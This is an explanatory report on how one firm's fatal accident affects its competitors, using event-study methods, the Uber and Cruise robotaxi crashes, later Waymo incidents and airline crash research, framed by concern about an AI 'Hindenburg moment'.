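# Whether a fatal accident at one developer slows its rivals or helps them

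## What can one firm's fatal accident do to its rivals?

When one company's product kills people, the accident also affects companies that sell something similar. Economists have studied these effects after bankruptcies, product recalls, plane crashes and data breaches, and the results vary. Some competitors gain customers, while others lose customers, or lose time and money to new rules, although they did nothing wrong. Here, the accident firm is the firm whose product or trial caused the deaths or serious harm, and a rival is a firm that competes with it and had no part in the accident.

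A crash at one airline can both help and hurt its rivals. Some travellers lose trust in that airline and book with another, while others lose trust in aircraft altogether and stay at home. Whether the other airlines sell more tickets or fewer depends on which reaction is stronger.

The same question arises in artificial intelligence, where a few developers compete to build the most capable systems. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a "Hindenburg moment" for AI "very plausible" as companies rush to deploy more advanced tools. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and the passenger airship business never recovered. People still wanted to cross the Atlantic, and they were soon doing so by aeroplane.

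### How an accident reaches other firms

The switching effect is what a rival gains when customers, investors or staff leave the firm that had the accident and move to the rival. It depends on people seeing the rival as safer and on the rival having room for them. For example, an airline whose planes are already full gains little when passengers leave a competitor.

The contagion effect is the rival's loss when the accident lowers trust in the whole industry or technology. Outsiders often cannot tell which part of a product failed, so they value similar products less. After the 2013 data breach at the American retailer Target, Kashmiri, Nicol and Hsu (2017) found share-price losses across roughly 168 other retailers, with larger losses at the firms most similar to Target. EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to research on how firms' news affects their competitors, summarises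 this study and many others.

Regulatory spillover is the new rules, pauses and inquiries that rivals face because of another firm's accident. It is separate from customer fear, since a regulator can close a market even when customers are not afraid. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2013), in *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain*, cite recalls of toys with unsafe lead content as a case where investors could fear costly restrictions on a whole industry. Regulatory spillover usually costs rivals money, but a firm that already meets the new standard may gain if its competitors have to redesign.

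An accident can also make loans and insurance more expensive for rivals, because lenders and insurers deal with whole industries and bad news about one firm can raise the price for the rest. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that firms paid significantly higher loan spreads (the margin a lender charges above a benchmark rate) when they borrowed within the two years surrounding a competitor's bankruptcy filing. The increase was largest in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and smaller in industries with few firms. Those lenders were reacting to default, so the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effect of an accident, but the mechanism is the same. An insurer that has just paid for one maker's accident has reason to raise premiums for the others or stop covering the product.

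A firm in trouble can also lose staff. *Talent in distressed firms* describes how fund managers who owned 30% of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi vetoed a generous pay package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He and his brother Charles then left, taking several senior executives and key client accounts with them. Engineers who are ashamed of an accident, or who expect layoffs after it, could likewise leave for a rival. An accident could equally discourage talented people from working in the field.

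Finally, rivals can learn from the accident. If investigators publish the cause, every other firm finds out which design fails without having an accident of its own. A rival whose product has the same flaw must first stop and fix it, which may delay the product but prevent a later accident. How much rivals learn depends on how much the investigators or the firm that had the accident disclose.

### When fear outweighs switching

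A small example shows how switching and contagion combine. Suppose a firm sells 400 units a year and its rivals together sell 600. After a fatal accident, the firm loses 200 customers, of whom 100 switch to rivals and 100 leave the market. If fear also drives away 10% of the rivals' original 600 customers, the rivals lose 60 and have a net gain of 40. If fear drives away 20%, they lose 120 and have a net loss of 20. They break even if fear drives away 100 of the 600, or 16.7%, because that equals the number they gained from switching.

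Rivals can therefore gain sales even when the industry's total sales fall. In the 10% case, the total drops from 1,000 to 840, but the rivals sell more than before.

The break-even point depends heavily on how big the accident firm was. Keep the other assumptions the same, so that the accident firm always loses half its customers and half of those go to rivals, and vary only its share of the market:

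| Accident firm's sales | Rivals' sales | Customers who move to rivals | Fear loss at which rivals break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 25 | 2.8% |
| 400 | 600 | 100 | 16.7% |
| 700 | 300 | 175 | 58.3% |

When a small firm has the accident, its rivals have few customers to win and many of their own to lose, so a little fear is enough to leave the rest of the industry worse off. An accident at the market leader gives rivals much more to gain, but it probably also frightens more people, so the bottom row somewhat overstates how well rivals would do.

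One rival can also lose customers even when rivals gain overall. If the 600 customers are split evenly between two firms, each firm loses 10% of its own to fear, and the closer competitor takes 90 of the 100 switchers, that competitor finishes 60 customers ahead and the other finishes 20 behind. A regulator can also wipe out the rivals' combined gain. A three-month suspension of every maker's product would cost them about 150 of their 600 yearly sales, more than all the customers they stood to win.

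### Four meanings of "slowed" and "helped"

People who say that an accident helped or slowed a rival may mean its sales, as in the example, but they may also mean its market value, development schedule or safety effort. Market value is what investors will pay for the firm. The development schedule is the set of dates on which the firm reaches its next approval, launch or more capable product. Safety effort is the money, staff and time the firm spends on preventing an accident of its own.

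Rivals' sales and share prices can move in opposite directions after an accident. Suppose rivals' sales rise from 600 units to 640, but new testing rules cut their profit on each unit from $10 to $9. Sales are up by almost 7%, yet total profit has fallen 4%, from $6,000 to $5,760, and a sensible investor would pay less for the firms. Kini and colleagues describe the same combination in real recalls, where some rivals may sell more while the prospect of new standards for design, testing and packaging puts downward pressure on their share prices.

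In the short run, more safety work tends to slow development. A rival that halts its own trials to look for the same fault spends more on safety and loses months. A rival may instead cut its testing short to reach the accident firm's customers first.

In a race, an accident can slow a rival and still improve its position. If the accident delays the firm that had it by twelve months and a rival by three, the rival gains nine months on that firm. The three-month delay matters for how soon a dangerous technology arrives, while the nine-month gain affects who gets there first.

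The four outcomes also take different amounts of time to appear. Share prices react within hours. Sales take months to show a pattern, and Kini and colleagues followed recalling firms' sales over one- and two-year windows. Rules may take years to write and longer to delay a product, so a rival that seems to have gained a week after an accident can look worse off two years later.

### How researchers measure the effect on share prices

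Much of the research on rivals concerns market value, because a listed firm has a share price for every trading day. The standard method is the event study, which measures how far share prices moved around a dated event beyond what the general market explains. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure.

The researcher fixes the date of the event and a short event window around it, often the day itself and the day after. Next comes an earlier stretch of ordinary trading, the estimation window; MacKinlay mentions 120 days as one choice and uses 250 in an example of his own. Over that stretch the researcher fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's:

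normal return = a + b × market return

Here b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is its average drift apart from the market. The estimation window leaves out the event because the accident would distort the estimate of the normal return. For each day of the event window, the researcher subtracts the normal return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that the market's movement does not explain. The sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

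Suppose a rival's share has a = 0.02% and b = 1.2. On the day of the accident the market falls by 1%, so the normal return is 0.02% + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.18%. The share actually falls by 3%, which makes the abnormal return −1.82%. The next day the market rises by 0.5%, so the normal return is 0.62%. The share rises by only 0.2%, and the abnormal return is −0.42%. Over the two days the accident appears to have cost the rival 2.24% of its value.

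That figure is meaningful only if it is large compared with the share's movements in ordinary weeks. If the share's daily abnormal return typically varies by 2% in either direction, the typical error over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%, so a loss of 2.24% could easily be due to chance.

### The test that Lang and Stulz introduced

Research on bankruptcy turned the event study into a test of switching against contagion. *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) grouped the competitors of firms that announced bankruptcy into portfolios weighted by firm size and measured how the portfolios' value changed. If the competitors' shares fall along with the bankrupt firm's, investors have read the news as bad for the whole industry, but if they rise while the bankrupt firm's fall, investors expect the competitors to take its business.

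The bankrupt firm's competitors lost 1% on average. They lost more in heavily indebted industries and in industries where their shares had usually moved together with the bankrupt firm's. In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors instead gained about 2.2%, according to EventStudyTools. This makes sense because when only a few firms remain and they can afford to expand, each can expect a good share of the customers. Cheng and McDonald's *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* found a similar split in transport, where surviving airlines' shares rose after a bankruptcy in their industry and surviving railroads' shares fell.

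A 1% loss across rivals can add up to a large sum because together they are usually worth far more than the firm in trouble. Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija (1997; also reported by EventStudyTools) estimated that competitors lost only 0.56% of their value over three days, but that this came to about $3.32 for every dollar the bankrupt firm lost.

These numbers don't carry over directly to accidents. A bankrupt firm may disappear and leave all its customers behind, while most firms survive an accident. A bankruptcy may also reflect weak demand more than a dangerous product. Jindal and Slotegraaf (2023), in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy*, report that the troubled firm's own share price falls by more than 20% on average for bankruptcies, and by about 1% or less for recalls.

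Safety recalls are a closer match. Kini and colleagues collected 816 of them from 2006 to 2010, covering cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods. The recalling firms lost an average of 1.72% of their market value over an eleven-day window, roughly $286 million each, and their main suppliers lost 1.23%. Rivals' shares fell only weakly, but they fell further when the recalling firm's shares did, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between firms. This pattern indicates contagion. The sample mixes trivial and deadly faults, however, and EventStudyTools describes later recall research in which customers' switching to rivals has a stronger effect, and can outweigh contagion, when the hazard is severe or the recalling firm responds passively.

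A small average effect on rivals can also hide two large effects that cancel out, a general loss of trust and a gain in customers from the firm that had the accident. Researchers can separate them by comparing close competitors with distant ones, since both suffer from the loss of trust but only the close ones have many customers to win. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) uses this method for airlines, based on the overlap between each carrier's markets and those of the airline that crashed.

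### What share prices leave out

The main difficulty in studying fatal accidents is that there are so few of them. MacKinlay calculated that with a true effect of 1%, typical noise of 2% and a single event, a standard test detects the effect 8% of the time, barely above the 5% rate at which it reports an effect that isn't there. With 20 events it detects the effect 61% of the time, and with 50 events, 94%. Twenty rivals of one accident firm provide less evidence than twenty accidents, because the rivals all face the same news on the same day and their shares move together.

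Other news also complicates these studies. EventStudyTools' *Event study application blueprint* advises researchers to remove or flag events whose windows contain other important announcements. A researcher with 800 recalls can drop a few dozen, but if a rival published its earnings on the day of the only accident in a study, dropping that accident would leave nothing to analyze.

Even a clean stock-price measurement records only what investors expected that day, and investors may be wrong or simply upset. *Sentiment and stock prices* puts the average stock-market loss after an aviation disaster at more than $60 billion, against an estimated actual loss of no more than $1 billion, and finds that prices reversed within two days. A market-wide fall that large also distorts the measurement, because subtracting the market's return removes part of the fear the researcher wants to measure. Researchers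 who want to know the outcomes have to measure them directly, as *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* does with fares and passenger numbers after crashes.

Many of the relevant firms have no share price or have only recently started trading. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on 19 November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so an estimation window of 120 trading days will not be full until about May 2027. Its competitor OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). For shares with no history, researchers can set a to zero and b to one and subtract the market's return directly, but MacKinlay recommends this only where nothing better is possible. For firms with no traded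 shares, researchers have to use permits, launch dates, funding rounds and layoffs.

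## What happened to other self-driving car firms after the Uber and Cruise accidents?

Share prices are of little use for measuring how the accidents affected other firms. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, Cruise belonged to General Motors (GM), and Uber was still private in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Most of the evidence therefore comes from permits, launches, funding rounds and ride counts.

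### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if needed. Herzberg was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg six seconds before the impact, when she was 378 feet away. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that the car had to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and had given the software no way to alert the employee, who was looking down.

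Uber was responsible for much of this. It had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, over the objections of some employees. Rivals could therefore argue that their cars would not have done the same. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said within a week that he was confident Waymo's technology would have handled the situation.

### Which rivals stopped testing

Uber halted tests in all four of its test cities and did not return to public roads until 20 December 2018, nine months later. Some rivals stopped too. Nvidia, a chipmaker that was developing its own driving software, suspended its road tests to see what it could learn from the crash. Toyota paused tests of its fully automated mode on American roads, partly out of concern for the emotional effect on its test drivers. The start-up nuTonomy stopped in Boston at the city's request and restarted within weeks.

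Waymo and Cruise, the two strongest rivals, continued testing. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted Uber and welcomed its cars "with open arms", but on 26 March he suspended its testing in the state. He let other firms continue, including Waymo, which was already running cars in Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat.

California also dealt with Uber separately from other developers. Its Department of Motor Vehicles told Uber to address the crash before renewing a permit that was due to expire on 31 March. The state's new rules for testing without a driver took effect as planned on 2 April, and Waymo received the first permit under them in October.

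Rivals may have lost more in Congress. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have overridden many state rules and let each maker put up to 100,000 self-driving cars a year on the road without meeting every existing safety standard. The Senate's version stalled and expired at the end of 2018. Several senators had objected to it on safety grounds before the crash, so Herzberg's death probably hardened existing opposition. In February 2026 Waymo was still asking senators for uniform national rules.

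### Money, mileage and fear after the Uber crash

Investors kept funding Uber's rivals after its accident. In May 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, and GM added $1.1 billion. Honda followed in October with $750 million and a promise of $2 billion more over 12 years. By May 2019 investors valued Cruise at $19 billion.

Waymo also increased its testing in California, from about 350,000 miles in 2017 to almost 1.3 million in 2018, according to its annual reports to the state, and Cruise increased its own from about 130,000 to 450,000. In December 2018 Waymo opened a paid service around Phoenix, the metropolitan area where Herzberg had died. The firms had planned much of this before March, so it doesn't prove that they gained from the crash, but there is little sign that the crash delayed either of them.

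Nvidia's shares give a rough idea of the effect on market value. On 27 March, the day its suspension became public, they fell 7.8% while the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, an abnormal return of about −4.9%. That is one share on one day, during a wider sell-off of technology companies. Nvidia also supplied Uber, so investors may have been reacting to the loss of a customer as much as to doubts about the technology.

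Some of the public reaction to Uber's crash spread to other firms. People vandalised several Waymo cars in 2018, after the crash. In American Automobile Association surveys of about 1,000 adults, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had also been in the news that March. But the figure had been 78% in early 2017, before either crash, so fear returned to roughly its earlier level.

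Uber's self-driving programme continued for almost three years after the crash. In August 2018, five months after pausing its own tests, Toyota invested $500 million in Uber to develop self-driving cars together. In December 2020, after heavy losses and a pandemic that had cut demand for rides, Uber sold the self-driving unit, including its engineers and technology, to Aurora, a rival. By then, the losses may have been a bigger reason for the sale than the crash. Uber's app now offers rides in Waymo's robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) in Austin and Atlanta.

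### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Cruise's crash came five years later, on 2 October 2023, and the woman it injured survived. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

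A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was trying to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was severely injured. The driver of the Nissan fled.

Cruise's investigators stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical of the robotaxi. It had accelerated while the woman was in the crosswalk in front of it, and it could have avoided hitting her if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Its cameras showed her legs beneath the car while it was moving.

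When the Cruise car tried to pull over, it was aiming for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop after something has gone wrong. Other firms' cars shared this aim, and Arizona's rules of March 2018 had required driverless firms to state that their cars would achieve it. Every rival therefore had reason to check whether its own cars would try to pull over with a person underneath. Koopman addressed his lessons to any company that tests or runs automated vehicles on public roads.

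### Why California suspended only Cruise

Cruise's relations with San Francisco were already bad. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, had voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours throughout the city. City officials objected that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of firefighters. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise, but not Waymo, to scale back its operations.

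The day after the October crash, Cruise staff met with the DMV. According to the DMV's later order, the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and asked for the full recording. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

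The second reason could apply only to Cruise. Cruise's own investigators called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The DMV might still have acted if Cruise had shown it the whole video on 3 October. But the cover-up made it easier to treat the problem as Cruise's alone, rather than as a design flaw that other companies' cars could share.

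Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and the company later cut 24% of its staff. It returned cars to public roads in May 2024. In December GM stopped funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. In February 2025 it absorbed what remained of Cruise, which investors had valued at $30 billion four years earlier.

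### How the other robotaxi firms fared

Waymo kept its permits after the Cruise crash, but the crash may have delayed its expansion by a few weeks. San Francisco's city attorney went to court in January 2024 to stop driverless services from expanding in the city, and neighbouring San Mateo County opposed Waymo's plans to extend its service there. In February the Public Utilities Commission suspended Waymo's application to charge for rides in Los Angeles and south of San Francisco so that it could review it further, and it granted the application on 1 March.

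Motional, owned by Hyundai and the car-parts maker Aptiv, did worse. Aptiv announced in January 2024 that it would stop funding the company, and in May Motional paused its commercial service and laid off staff. Investors were losing patience with self-driving cars well before Cruise's crash, so the crash may not have been the cause. Ford and Volkswagen had shut down their joint developer, Argo AI, in October 2022.

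Other companies went on to launch robotaxi services. Tesla began a limited one in Austin in June 2025, and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose cars have no steering wheel, began carrying passengers in Las Vegas that September.

### Did Cruise's exit cause Waymo's growth?

Waymo grew enormously after its main competitor disappeared. The ride counts below come from its own announcements.

| Date | Waymo rides per week | Where Waymo could operate |
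|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | Phoenix and parts of San Francisco |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | San Francisco at all hours; permission for Los Angeles |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | San Francisco and Los Angeles open to everyone |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | Austin and Atlanta added during 2025 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | 13 areas fully open, two more with waiting lists |

The area Waymo covers grew from 218 square miles in February 2024 to about 1,890 in October 2026, and its population rose from 1.65 million to 11.3 million. By October 2024, The New York Times was describing Waymo as far ahead of the competition, particularly since Cruise's suspension.

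If riders leaving Cruise had caused this growth, it should have sped up soon after October 2023. Rides grew by about 14% a month between May 2023 and May 2024, which includes Cruise's exit, and by about 17% a month over the next nine months, when Cruise's former customers had long since found other ways to travel. There was no obvious jump after the exit, though the figures are too far apart to rule out a small one.

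Geography is also evidence against a large shift of riders from Cruise to Waymo. When Cruise stopped, it was serving San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami. Its riders could switch to Waymo immediately only in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo opened in Austin 17 months later, fully opened in Miami after two and a half years, and reached Dallas and Houston only in August 2026. Waymo also grew in places Cruise had never served commercially, such as Los Angeles.

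Cruise was also small compared with what Waymo later became. Cruise recalled 950 cars in 2023, while Waymo had 3,871 in service by June 2026. Even if Waymo had replaced every recalled car with one of its own, those replacements would account for only about a quarter of its fleet.

Waymo's money came mostly from its owner, Alphabet, which led the $5.6 billion round of October 2024 and, according to Bloomberg, supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion that Waymo raised in February 2026. Outside investors who had given up on Cruise could therefore have provided only a small part of Waymo's funding.

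Waymo had also won its most important San Francisco permit before the crash, at the same hearing as Cruise. Cruise's exit surely helped Waymo there by removing a competitor for riders and a steady source of bad news about robotaxis, but most of Waymo's growth would probably have happened anyway. GM's mention of an increasingly competitive market suggests that Waymo's progress helped persuade GM to close Cruise.

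### "Win alone, lose together"

People in the industry say that when one self-driving firm hurts someone, it damages trust in all of them, while the profit from a good service goes only to the firm that built it. In 2024, Koopman similarly wrote that the upheaval at Cruise would "likely have lasting effects throughout the industry".

After both accidents, regulators stopped the firm responsible and let its main rivals continue. Neither Waymo nor Cruise lost much time after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, and Waymo lost little after Cruise's crash in 2023.

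If one firm's accident harms the others, it most likely does so by reducing public trust, and experiments have found that people judge other AIs by one AI's failure. But AAA's national surveys show no rise in fear of self-driving cars after the Cruise crash in October 2023. The share of drivers who were afraid had already risen from 55% in 2022 to 68% in January 2023. It was 66% in January 2024 and 61% a year later. Few of the people surveyed had ever seen a robotaxi, so opinion in San Francisco may have moved differently.

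Outsiders have trouble telling a careful firm from a careless one. Reporters at the broadcaster AZ Family found federal records of at least 202 crashes involving Waymo cars in Arizona between 2021 and 2024, but the records were heavily redacted and did not show who was at fault (Boing Boing, 2025). *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a later study by IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, provides better evidence. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Such figures protect a careful firm from another's accident if people hear of them and believe them.

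Consequences for the whole industry have tended to come later, through politics. In October 2026 California passed a law that lets the state fine any robotaxi company whose cars impede emergency services. San Francisco had complained in 2023 that both Cruise and Waymo cars did this. Earlier in 2026 Senator Ed Markey had asked self-driving firms about the remote workers who help their cars in difficulty. Only Waymo turned out to employ such workers overseas, but Markey asked for a federal inquiry into practices across the industry.

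### Deaths in 2025 and 2026

No fatal crash since then has tested the industry as Herzberg's death did. In August 2026 the Denver newspaper Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars and reported that Waymo was at fault in none.

The first fatal collision involving an empty Waymo happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included the Waymo and killed a passenger in another car. Federal records showed no earlier fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, according to NBC Bay Area's Shaban. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that had slowed to turn. Another car then struck the rider and fled, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

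The third death, in Dallas on 7 August 2026, began much like the Cruise accident. A vehicle struck a man crossing the street and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which also hit him (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*). The man died, while the woman in San Francisco had survived. Even so, Waymo opened its Houston service 13 days later. There was no report of the car dragging him, and Alvarez praised Waymo for being open about the details. Texas has also been more welcoming to driverless cars than California, so openness alone may not explain why Waymo could keep expanding.

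Investors were equally calm when a Waymo car did hit somebody directly. On 23 January 2026 it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, began investigations. Ten days after the accident, Waymo announced the $16 billion funding round, which valued the company at $126 billion.

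### When California restricted Waymo

In November 2026, the firm in trouble was instead the market leader, Waymo. It had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software and began bringing the rides back in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

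Waymo said that the incidents on the Burlingame freeway had caused no injuries or collisions. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The DMV issued its order because the cars had repeated a mistake that Waymo was supposed to have fixed. It had issued no such order after three deaths in which Waymo was not at fault.

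The ban applied only in California, but Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides everywhere while it reviewed how its cars performed. The suspension affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, so most customers could still travel by a slower route.

California's order changed the terms of Waymo's own permit, as Potter explained in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, so it did not restrict Tesla, Zoox or anyone else. Tesla had little to lose in California because it still put a human supervisor in its Bay Area robotaxis.

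Three weeks earlier, on 22 October, a Tesla reportedly in "Full Self-Driving" mode killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California, according to Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*. Despite its name, the system in privately owned cars requires an attentive human driver, and California doesn't regulate it as a driverless service. The incidents the DMV cited against Waymo all involved Waymo's own cars, so there is no sign that the Tesla accident led to the ban.

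Tesla's best chance of gaining riders was in Austin and Miami, where it ran cars without supervisors and Waymo had withdrawn from the freeways, but it had limited capacity to serve them. By October its robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles without a supervisor, little more than 1% of Waymo's total. A Waymo customer in a hurry was more likely to call an Uber or Lyft with a human driver. By early December the ban was less than four weeks old, too recent for ride counts to show whether any rival had benefited.

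## Do rival airlines and aircraft makers gain from a crash?

Self-driving cars have had so few serious accidents that most of the evidence about them comes from single cases. Airlines have had hundreds of fatal crashes, and many airlines are publicly traded and publish their passenger numbers. Researchers can therefore measure the average effect of dozens of crashes on rivals' market value and sales.

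### Separating switching from contagion

Bosch and colleagues separated switching from contagion by fitting a line that relates each other airline's abnormal return to its overlap with the markets of the airline that crashed:

abnormal return = a + b × overlap

Passengers can switch only to an airline that flies where they want to go, so an airline with no overlap gains nothing from switching. Its predicted return is the constant, a. If a is negative, investors are marking down even airlines that don't compete with the accident firm, which is the contagion effect. The slope, b, measures the switching effect, which is how much an airline's return rises as its overlap with the accident firm increases.

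Suppose overlap runs from 0 to 1, a is −0.6% and b is 2%. An airline with no shared markets loses 0.6%, one with an overlap of 0.3 breaks even, and one with an overlap of 0.5 gains 0.4%. The average across airlines could easily be close to zero.

Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects in American crashes. Their constant reflects fear as well as anything else that moved airline shares on the same day, such as a change in the oil price. Over many crashes, these other influences should roughly cancel out.

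Studies that did not separate the effects have often found no effect on rivals. Havelaar's bachelor's thesis, *The Effect of Aviation Disasters on the Stock Market* (2018), examined 36 fatal crashes between October 2001 and April 2018. The airlines that crashed lost 3.2% over the day of the crash and the next trading day. Their main competitors gained 0.14%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Havelaar had no worldwide data on routes and relied on a business database's list of each airline's competitors, so the test could have missed a small switching effect. The competitors were down 2.2% after 17 trading days, while other airlines were up 2% after 30, but either drift is hard to connect to a crash several weeks earlier.

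*The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, reports that Chance and Ferris (1987) also found losses only at the airline that crashed. Akyildirim's team studied 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019 but found contagion to an index of aviation shares. An index mixes close competitors with distant ones and may include the firm that had the accident, so it is weak evidence about any particular rival.

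Investors may also judge airlines by type after a crash. In May 1996 a plane flown by ValuJet, a young low-cost airline, crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Other low-cost airlines' shares fell after the crash while the major airlines' shares rose, according to research by Nethercutt and Pruitt that Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines*. Investors seem to have treated the crash as a problem with low-cost airlines in general, which helped airlines that passengers already considered safer. These included Delta, which competed with ValuJet in Atlanta, where ValuJet was based.

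### Why rivals gain from small crashes and lose from large ones

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* that rivals' shares rise after crashes with few deaths and fall after crashes with many. The losses of the airline involved disappeared within a week after crashes with up to 10 deaths, but were larger and lasted longer after crashes with more than 100.

Publicity is the likely reason. A small crash gets little coverage, so few people worry about flying in general, and those who hear about it can avoid the airline. A disaster stays in the news for weeks and frightens even people who were never going to fly with the airline that crashed.

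Large crashes often happen to large airlines, which have more passengers to lose to rivals. If rivals' shares fall anyway, their losses from fear of flying must grow faster with the size of the crash than the gains they could make from passengers switching airlines.

The finding is based only on American carriers and concerns market value, not sales. The ValuJet crash also fits it poorly, because the major airlines' shares rose even though 110 people died. The death toll probably matters less when investors can easily see why one kind of airline is more dangerous than another.

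### Do passengers change airlines?

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) used 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985 to study passenger demand as well as share prices. Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) reviews their results. For the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline involved lost 1.3% of its market value on the first trading day and 1.5% over two days, or about $12 million at 1990 prices.

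Until 1978 the US government controlled fares and routes, and crashes in those years had almost no effect on passenger traffic at the airline involved. In 13 crashes after deregulation, the airline lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's passengers, mostly within two months. This estimate was only marginally statistically significant.

Other airlines' traffic hardly changed. The average estimated effect on them after deregulation was slightly negative and very imprecise. After the eight largest accidents, each with at least 100 deaths, other airlines may have carried about 1% more passengers for a month, but their share prices did not react. This conflicts with the losses that Ho and colleagues found after large crashes, though neither result is precise enough to rule out the other.

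Rivals' gains would be hard to detect even if every lost passenger switched to another airline. Suppose the airline that had the accident has 10% of the market and loses 12.5% of a month's traffic, the middle of Borenstein and Zimmerman's range. If those passengers, 1.25% of the market's total that month, all went to other airlines, those airlines' traffic would rise by 1.4%, which ordinary changes in weather, fares and holidays could easily hide. Rose doubted the estimates' apparent implication that most of the missing passengers had stayed at home, but there were too few crashes for the data to settle the question.

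The evidence of contagion is clearer in Taiwan. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* reports a study by Wong and Yeh (2003) of crashes there between 1981 and 1999. The airline that had the accident lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average, and other airlines temporarily lost about 5% of theirs. Some passengers may well have switched to the other airlines, but those airlines lost more passengers than they gained.

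The effect of a crash also depends on airline size. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* found that after a large carrier crashed, American passengers did not switch between large carriers, but small carriers lost passengers. Passengers worried by a large airline's crash may worry even more about a small airline they know little about. When a small carrier crashed, other small carriers raised their fares, perhaps because they expected to gain some of its customers. Large carriers did not start price wars against large rivals that had crashed.

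Passenger counts can understate how many people want to avoid an airline after a crash, because the airline may cut fares to keep its planes full. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' after Flight 261 crashed in January 2000, killing 88 people. The difference lasted only for the first months.

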